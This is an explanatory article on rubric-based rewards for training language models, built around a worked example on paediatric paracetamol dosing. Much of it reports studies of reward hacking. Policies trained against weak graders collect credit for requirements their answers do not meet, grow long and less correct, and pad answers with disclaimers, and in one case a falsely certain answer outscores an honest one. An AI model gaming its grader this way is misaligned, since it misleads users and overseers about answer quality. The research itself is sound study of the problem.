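The best method gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one mark out of 10, instead of using the formula to add up separate verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues say that fixed weights can be brittle. But a single mark doesn't show whether an answer lost points for its dose or its tone, and the judge may again let one make up for the other.

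### One medical question, six criteria

Suppose a parent in Britain writes that a three-year-old who weighs 15 kg has a fever but seems otherwise well, and asks how much paracetamol to give. A rubric for this prompt might look like this.

| Criterion | Points | Kind | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gives a single dose of 150 to 225 mg | 10 | Fact to check | A model extracts the amount and a program compares it with the range |
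| 2. Says to wait at least four hours between doses and give no more than four in 24 hours | 6 | Fact to check | The same, with two numbers |
| 3. Warns that other medicines may contain paracetamol | 5 | Mention to detect | An LLM judge |
| 4. Suggests aspirin | −8 | Mention to detect | An LLM judge |
| 5. Advises a level of urgency that suits a child who is otherwise well | 5 | Judgment call | Doctors, or an LLM judge tested against them |
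| 6. Sounds clear and calm to a worried parent | 4 | Judgment call | Parents, or a reward model fitted to their choices |

The range in criterion 1 comes from the usual dose of 10 to 15 mg per kilogram. Once someone has written the range down, the program can check an answer against it without medical knowledge. The judge of criterion 4 also needs no medical knowledge, such as the fact that aspirin can cause a rare but serious illness in children. But it must distinguish "you could try aspirin" from "never give aspirin", which a search for the word "aspirin" would confuse.

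Criteria 5 and 6 are both judgment calls, but they need different judges. Doctors should judge whether a fever can wait until morning, since that is a medical question, while parents can best judge whether a sentence is calming.

An answer can earn at most 30 points. One that gives the dose as 500 mg, more than twice the top of the range, but does everything else well gets 20, or 67%. An answer that gives only the right dose and intervals gets 16, or 53%. Scoring each criterion separately identifies the dosing error, but good advice elsewhere can still outweigh it.

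### How far doctors agree

The best-known rubrics of this kind are the ones doctors wrote for HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. The project involved 262 physicians and produced about 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points and belongs to one of five groups: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality, and instruction following. GPT-4.1 normally grades the responses.

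To test the grader, OpenAI had physicians judge answers against 34 criteria that many conversations share. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 verdicts. Two physicians judged nearly every case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases about whether the answer met the criterion. Physicians marked 77% of cases as met, and two people guessing at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time, which is higher than the physicians' rate but not by a wide margin.

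GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. It scored 0.709 on a measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, where 1 is perfect. The physicians' scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test of GPT-4.1 on a sample and got 0.707.

Borgohain and Mariathas used three language models to classify the requirements in the shared criteria as factual, procedural or normative. Physicians disagreed more about the normative ones, as one might expect of judgment calls, but this explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement. The test was weak because most of the requirements counted as normative and the three models often classified them differently. By theme, disagreement was highest for criteria about asking the user for more context (30%) and lowest for those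 about expressing uncertainty (19%).

Missing information made more difference. Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases where the prompt was ambiguous or left out something relevant, and in 13% where it didn't. The rate was also only 13% where the medicine itself was uncertain. If the parent hadn't given the child's weight, doctors might well differ over whether an answer that assumes 15 kg meets criterion 1, even though the criterion is about a number. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation, and most of the disagreement has no known cause.

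The 34 shared criteria are also unusual. When *Does the Citation Matter?* applied HealthBench's rubrics to the AI summaries in Google's search results, 85% of the criteria it used each belonged to a single conversation. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on criteria of that kind. It adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine and had pairs of physicians judge answers against the criteria. The paired physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts, or 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test, used a newer grader built on GPT-5.1. On the measure that gave GPT-4.1 its 0.709, this grader scored 0.78 against one group of physicians and 0.74 against another.

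A judge that matches doctors this well is good enough to compare models on thousands of criteria, because many of its mistakes will average out. But a second doctor would often reject its verdict on a single criterion in a single answer.

### A program for some criteria and a judge for the rest

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RLR3, a Huawei system that chooses a grader for each criterion. It trains models that answer questions about images, such as what a chart shows or how many objects are in a photograph.

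Several leading language models propose criteria for each question, and a further step merges them into one rubric. Each criterion has a tag. If the tag names a type of value, such as a time, a list or a position in the image, a language model extracts that value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. All other criteria go to an LLM judge, which gives no, half or full credit.

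The extractor doesn't receive the correct value, because it might copy that value instead of extracting the one in the answer. Neither the extractor nor the judge receives the image, because either might solve the problem itself and attribute its solution to the answer.

Yu and colleagues also forbid rubric writers from presenting a judgment as a check. For example, a model could label the statement "the answer correctly says that the man in the red hat is left of the bicycle" true or false, and a program could confirm that the label is "true", but the program would then be checking the model's judgment. Under their rule, a program may check only a value that appears in the answer.

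The extractor can still make mistakes. An answer to the parent might recommend 7.5 ml of a syrup that contains 120 mg in 5 ml. That dose is 180 mg, which is within the range, but checking it requires converting millilitres to milligrams. If the extractor returns 7.5 or 120, the program will fail a correct answer without any sign of an error.

A program can check about 61% of the criteria in the data used to train RLR3's grader, and 85% of the questions had at least one such criterion. These shares are probably high because the material is full of charts, diagrams and sums. In the paracetamol rubric, a program can check two of the six criteria.

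RLR3 marks some criteria as essential and gives zero reward to an answer that fails any of them or earns only partial credit on two or more. If the dose is an essential criterion, the answer that recommends 500 mg gets zero and the terse answer keeps its 53%. The rule is only as reliable as the grading of the essential criteria.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B on three public collections of questions, once with RLR3 and once with ordinary RLVR. The table shows average scores over 15 benchmarks. The model averaged 73.5 before training.

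| Training questions | RLVR | RLR3 |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

RLR3 scored higher each time, by about one to two points. The researchers saved a copy of the model every 100 steps and reported whichever copy did best on these same benchmarks. They did this for both methods, but it inflates both methods' scores and makes small differences harder to trust. RLR3 also differs from RLVR in several ways, including extra criteria, the gate and a rescaling of scores, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of choosing a grader for each criterion.

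Yu and colleagues also tested the grader by itself, with and without the program. Accuracy on ordinary answers was almost the same when the model judged everything (95.3%) as when the program was included (95.0%). On answers built to fool the grader, the program reduced the share of criteria given undeserved credit from 21.2% to 18.0%. For answers that reasoned at length but never stated a conclusion, the share fell from 15.1% to 11.5%. The program therefore helps a little, mostly on answers that a policy might produce by exploiting loopholes, but the extractor still lets many bad answers through. Long training gives a policy more time to find those answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures such grading errors criterion by criterion.

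Rubrics can improve answers about images even when no program checks any of the criteria. In *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), an LLM judge graded every criterion. A single confirmed mistake of a kind listed in the rubric, such as a typical misreading of the image, cancelled all other credit. The model also did better than one trained only on whether its final answers were right. Some of RLR3's advantage over RLVR may therefore come simply from having more criteria.

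A milder option is to combine both kinds of criteria in one sum but weight them separately. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) does this with what it calls hard rules and principles. One bad extraction then no longer reduces the reward to zero, but style can still offset errors, as is usual with a sum.

### Comparing answers on taste, checking them on facts

A yes-or-no verdict works better for judging the dose than the tone. Most competent answers to the parent will sound reasonably calm, so nearly all of them pass criterion 6 and the policy learns almost nothing from it. A score out of 10 would separate them, but only if a 7 means the same thing across prompts and runs of the judge. Picking the calmer of two answers is easier.

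Comparing answers is the wrong way to grade the dose. If one answer says 500 mg and another says 300 mg, the second is closer, but both are wrong and neither deserves a reward. A program can check each answer separately.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, built both procedures into one reward at Alibaba. Their system, OpenRS, first has an LLM judge list the ways in which two answers differ. The judge then writes weighted criteria for those differences and compares the answers on each, from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better). Separate programs check whatever they can, such as length, format or a known answer. The reward is

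reward = (w₁v₁ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ) + γ(φ₁ + … + φₘ)

Each v is the result of one comparison, and w is its weight. Each φ is 1 if the answer passes a check and −1 if it fails, and γ sets how much the checks count. During training, the policy generates a group of answers to each prompt, and OpenRS compares one of them, picked at random, with each of the others. For 8 answers, this takes 7 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair.

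The first part of the reward, the judge's style score, always lies between −2 and 2. If γ is above 2, better style can't make up for failing one more check than another answer, so the sum ranks the two answers as a gate on that check would. At a γ of 0.3, a failed check lowers the reward by only 0.6, which a modest lead in style can offset.

OpenRS averaged 89.4% on four tests of picking the better answer, compared with 84.3% for the best conventional reward model in the study, but it ran on a far larger language model. When both judges were built on Qwen3-8B, the averages were 82.6% and 77.6%, so most of the advantage doesn't come from size. When Jia and colleagues had the large judge score answers one at a time under the same principles, its average fell from 89.4% to 86.1%.

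They also trained a policy with each kind of reward. The table shows its average over five benchmarks, along with two of the five.

| Reward | Average | JudgeMark-v2 | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward model | 68.4 | 43.8 | 78.9 |
| OpenRS, answers scored singly | 69.4 | 49.4 | 77.2 |
| OpenRS, answers compared in pairs | 71.3 | 54.4 | 79.1 |

Nearly three-quarters of the three-point improvement comes from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model can judge writing. The score on short factual questions barely changed. OpenRS seems to have improved the policy's judgment and its handling of instructions without reducing its accuracy or noticeably increasing it. The evidence comes from one policy trained once with each reward. The method also used a lot of compute, with the judge occupying 128 processors and scoring taking 45% of the time in each training step.

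OpenRS can check a fact only if it has the correct answer in advance. Otherwise, the judge compares the two responses on accuracy as it does on other criteria and, like RewardAgent's fact checker, will miss an error that both responses share.

### Who writes the rubric

Two doctors can agree on every medical fact in the parent's question and still rank the same two answers differently. The first answer gives the right dose, intervals and warning, but is curt and sends the family to hospital for no good reason. It meets criteria 1, 2 and 3, for 21 points out of 30, or 70%. The second answer gets the dose, warning, urgency and tone right but doesn't say how often to repeat the dose, so it gets 24 points, or 80%. If the other doctor would give criterion 2 twelve points instead of six, the first answer gets 27 out of 36 (75%) and the second gets 24 out of 36 (67%). The first answer now ranks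 higher, and checking the facts can't settle which doctor's weighting is right.

Choosing the criteria matters as much as weighting them. *Rubrics as Rewards* includes the rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the calculated total is 780 units and the recommended starting dose is about 150. A model turned this answer into six positive criteria worth 22 points in total. Only one, worth 5 points, is for giving the recommended amount. The others are for giving the formula, the steps, the reason for caution and the patient's details.

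An answer that says only "about 150 over four hours" therefore gets 23%, even though that is exactly what the user asked for. One that explains everything but wrongly recommends 390 could get 77%. Almost every criterion can be checked, but the rubric as a whole still reflects a judgment that showing the working matters more than reaching the right number, which suits a medical student better than a doctor in a hurry.

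Even the dose involves judgment. A common rule of thumb is to give half of the calculated amount first, which would be 390, but the reference answer gives a more cautious 150. A program that checks for 150 would enforce that judgment as if it were a fact.

Language models wrote the rubrics for most of this training, and model-written rubrics have typical faults. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which deals with models that operate a computer, reports that these rubrics often add requirements the task never stated. They also contain criteria that depend on one another, so they penalize one mistake several times. Someone who uses the wrong formula for the bicarbonate fails both the criterion for the formula and the one for the steps, and loses 8 points out of 22.

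Despite such faults, the model-written rubrics that drew on a reference answer trained a policy about as well as the doctors' rubrics did (35.9% and 34.8% on HealthBench, respectively). Exact weights may also matter less than they appear to in the worked examples. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional, the score rose slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. However, these scores are averages over 1,000 conversations, and HealthBench's doctors decided what counted as a good score.

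*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's doctors gave no clear reason for ranking one point above another, and proposes deriving criteria from published medical guidelines. This would make the choices easier to trace, but guidelines also contain choices and differ between countries. Criterion 2 follows British packs of children's paracetamol, which allow four doses in 24 hours, while American packs allow five.

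Hisada and colleagues graded the same models against HealthBench criteria that had only been translated into Japanese and against criteria that physicians had also adapted, for instance by replacing emergency numbers, drugs and blood-pressure limits. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the adapted criteria, while repeating the grading alone changed 7.3%. The ranking of the models stayed much the same. A benchmark can still be useful with that many wrong verdicts, but when the verdicts are used as a reward, each wrong one affects how the policy is trained. A language model drafted most of the adaptations that the physicians accepted, but the physicians made the decisions about points.

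In OpenRS, the judge writes new criteria for each pair of answers but follows a general guide to which principles matter most. Experts wrote the first version of this guide. A language model then proposed thousands of small edits, and the system kept the versions whose verdicts best matched people's choices in about 2,000 preference pairs. This raised accuracy on one benchmark from 85.4% to 90.7%. When no program can check whether an answer is correct, the weight given to correctness therefore depends on those preferences. If the people who labelled the pairs often chose a polished answer over a correct one, the search would have favored edits that gave correctness less weight.

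## Training against rubrics: gains in score and losses in accuracy

A policy trained on a rubric can raise its score by writing better answers or by learning which failures the grader overlooks and which faults the rubric doesn't list. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI tried to distinguish these two causes of higher scores.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. One LLM judge, the grader, supplied the reward. A panel of three stronger models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers, but its grades were not used in training. The grader and the panel used the same rubrics, so if the grader's score rose and the panel's didn't, the difference had to come from how the models applied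 them.

The researchers ran the experiment with a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in each field.

### Credit for requirements that answers don't meet

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria that the grader had newly accepted since the last check. They then calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

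| Prompts | Weak grader, first check | Weak grader, last check | Strong grader, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of medical training with the weak grader, the whole panel rejected nearly two-thirds of the new credit. The rejected share rose by about as much when the researchers trained models two and four times as large. With the strong grader, the rejected share did not trend upward.

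Scores on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by doctors, followed a similar pattern. With the weak grader, the model's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then slipped to 27.7%, while the scores the grader gave it kept rising. With the strong grader, the model ended at 31.6%.

A language model sorted about 53,000 of the wrongly accepted criteria into three kinds of error, which were almost equally common. In the first, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement. For example, an answer about paracetamol might give the interval between doses but not the daily limit. In the second, the grader treated something the answer only implied as if it were stated. In the third, it accepted a remark on the right subject that didn't make the required point. The strong grader made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions.

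The panel can also be wrong about medicine. The researchers compared its members with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field, using a measure on which 100 is perfect. Panel members scored 79 to 81, the strong grader 80, and the weak grader about 75. By this test the strong grader was as accurate as the panel members, so some of the 15–21% may be the panel's mistakes. The rise under the weak grader is harder to attribute to such mistakes, because the panel stayed the same throughout.

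In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested more directly whether a grader's credit depends on what an answer contains. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met one criterion. GPT-4o mini still gave credit for that criterion 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so 69.8% of the time. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements and kept the required content, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. GPT-5.5 may have left traces of the required content in some answers, which would make the graders look worse than they are.

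In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. An answer that only mentions that guidelines vary by region gets the same credit, so the reward does not train the model to ask.

None of this shows which weaknesses in a grader cause a policy to exploit it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for studying this question, in which researchers give the grader a known bias and observe how it affects training.

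### Better by the rubric, worse without it

A more accurate grader can't correct for what the rubric omits. To look for this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the original model and the medical model trained with the strong grader on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

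The table gives the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points and factual correctness fell by 0.85. The size of the fall depends on how the judges scored correctness. They had instructions to give a 5 to an answer with one or two false claims and a 3 to one with three or four, whatever its length, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. Training had made the answers nearly three times as long, so they would contain more false claims even if each claim was as reliable as before.

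Most of the increase in errors may have come from answers making more claims overall. The researchers followed 200 prompts through training and found that as answers met more of the criteria that reward including something, they made more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The correlation with the share of claims that were false was about zero. The trained model may therefore have lost little or no factual precision, but a patient reading one of its answers would still see more errors.

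The decline was smaller on HealthBench's prompts, where factual correctness fell by 0.42 and overall quality by 0.24. The judges preferred the original model in about 57% of the comparisons that had a clear winner.

### Points for a mention

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics put too much weight on what an answer should include and too little on what it should avoid. A language model sorted nearly 13,000 criteria from 500 of the rubrics by what they told the grader to look for. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalise unwanted content or require the grader to check whether the answer is true carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the second group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, rose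 the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

Some presence criteria reward an answer for mentioning a topic, even if what it says is false. An answer can satisfy "discusses treatment options" by naming a treatment that doesn't work. But more than half of the presence weight went to criteria that require a specific, correct statement, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. These criteria still leave the rest of the answer unchecked. In the paracetamol rubric, an answer with the right dose earns 10 points for the dose even if the next sentence says that every fever needs antibiotics.

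*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) gives an extreme case involving a question that the available evidence can't answer. Under a rubric written by a language model, an answer claiming a probability of 0.0% scored 64 points higher than an honest answer.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational. The researchers didn't compare a policy trained on rubrics full of presence criteria with one trained on balanced rubrics, and they ran each setup only once. They note that the decline was smaller on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight goes to avoiding or checking something. But the model tested there had trained on the same lopsided rubrics, and the judges who rated its answers didn't see HealthBench's criteria, so the comparison is weak evidence about the cause.

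### Adding up the same criteria differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead attributes the problem to adding up the points. A weighted sum gives a reminder to drink water as much credit as an equally weighted decision about whether a child needs to go to hospital, though the reminder is far easier to produce. The researchers edited 300 medical answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

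They then trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, combining the criteria in several ways. The table gives two HealthBench scores. One uses the criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training criteria. The other uses criteria that doctors agreed on for judging whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user.

| Training | Criteria for each conversation | Doctors' shared criteria |
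|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Criteria in groups, with credit only if all in a group hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall mark for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups rewritten, with failures that cancel credit | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When the whole prompt was "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the weighted sum wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the answer not bury the referral in text. Making answers 42% shorter barely helped on average, so length alone wasn't the problem.

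Changing the sum helped, but even the best version recovered less than 40% of the loss. The rest of the loss may come from important faults that the rubrics omit. The harm varied by subject. On writing tasks, two judges working without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model to the original.

The weighted sum seems to have done little damage to the model's medical knowledge while making it worse at telling people what they needed to hear first. Accuracy on MedQA's exam questions fell from 65.2% to 62.6%, and it hardly changed in a model twice the size.

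Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a method from exam scoring, which they call Rubric Response Theory. It treats each criterion as a test question with a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the criterion separates good answers from bad ones. For an answer of quality z,

P(the answer meets the criterion) = Φ(a(z − b))

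where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts a and b from the prompt and the wording of the criterion. The reward is the value of z that best explains which criteria the answer met and missed, with some allowance for the fact that very high and very low quality are rare.

Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and each has a discrimination of 1. One answer meets the two easier criteria and another meets the two harder ones. If every criterion is worth the same number of points, adding up the points gives both answers the same reward. If quality follows a standard normal distribution, the new method gives the first answer 0.34 and the second 0.25, because missing an easy criterion is strong evidence of a poor answer.

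Difficulty isn't the same as importance, though. If a small model usually gets the paracetamol dose wrong, the dose is the hard criterion, and an answer that gets it wrong can score higher than one that gets it right but omits something easy. The formula doesn't use the 10 points a doctor assigned to the dose. The method also assumes that all the criteria measure one shared quality, so it recombines accuracy and tone, which the rubric listed separately. Yazdani and colleagues suggest using several quality scores for rubrics whose criteria conflict.

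On Qwen3.5-4B, their method raised the share of rubric criteria met by 1.7 points over the weighted sum, but it made almost no difference on two other models. It produced shorter answers on all three. It also roughly halved the number of calls to the judge by choosing the most informative criteria to check, and scored within 0.1 points of the weighted sum with every criterion judged. Each result comes from one training run. The scores count criteria met, so they don't show whether the answers became more accurate.

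### Rubrics that change during training

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that a trick aimed at one criterion doesn't always raise the score. They used GPT-4o mini as the grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, check the answers every 20 steps.

On the hard part of HealthBench, Qwen3-8B's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% and then averaged 28.2% late in training. Dropping half the criteria during training raised the late average to 30.1%. On science questions, it raised the late average from 50.4% to 57.4%. Dropout made much less difference to the peak scores, which were 31.2% without it and 31.5% with it in medicine, and 67.5% and 69.8% in science. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would therefore have given higher scores than continuing to train with dropout.

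It is hard to know when to stop training, because the stronger judge costs about 20 times as much per word or more. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They give the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

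In the medical test by Yang and colleagues, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate a policy's answers did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. It lowered the late average to 27.0%, perhaps because it concentrated the reward on the criteria the policy was already learning to exploit.

Other methods add new criteria as training proceeds. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) turns differences between the current policy's answers and those of a reference model into criteria, and reports gains of up to 8% over fixed rubrics. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a system for writing research reports whose rubrics change along with the policy, partly because a model that writes criteria from memory may lack the knowledge to judge such reports. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), DR Tulu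 keeps adding negative rules against new kinds of reward hacking. Such rules deal directly with faults that the original rubric omits, but the model that writes them has to notice the faults first.

*MetaRubric* changes both the grading and the rubric. For each criterion, the grader separately scores whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it, then uses the lowest of the three scores. Overall support for the answer's claims also caps the total reward, so unsupported claims can lower the reward even if no criterion covers them.

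At the end of each training stage, the system gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy fails most often. It can also reword an unclear criterion, for example from "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It keeps the new wording only if it brings the grader's judgments closer to those of a panel of reference judges on held-out answers, and if a separate check finds that the requirement hasn't changed.

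Fan and Yoon used PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, to measure the accuracy of models trained with MetaRubric without relying on a rubric. Compared with ordinary training on a fixed rubric, MetaRubric raised accuracy from 72.4% to 78.4% for Qwen3-4B, from 70.0% to 76.8% for Qwen3-8B, and from 51.6% to 72.0% for a small Gemma model. But other training algorithms achieved most of these gains without MetaRubric's changes. MetaRubric scored only 0.2 to 1.8 points higher than the best of them, based on one run of each.

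Revising the rubric seems to have mattered more than the stricter grading. MetaRubric brought Qwen3-4B to 13.0% on the accuracy part of HealthBench's hard questions. Freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered that score by 3.2 points, and removing the evidence checks lowered it by 1.2.

*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric before training begins. One of Fan and Yoon's results suggests that better wording may not be enough. When they trained Qwen3-4B again from the start using only MetaRubric's final rubric, it scored 9.0% on the same questions, barely above the untrained model's 8.8% and below the 10.6% from ordinary training with the original rubric. They suggest that criteria revised to correct mistakes a model makes late in training are less useful at the beginning. Each version was trained only once, so the difference could also be due to chance.
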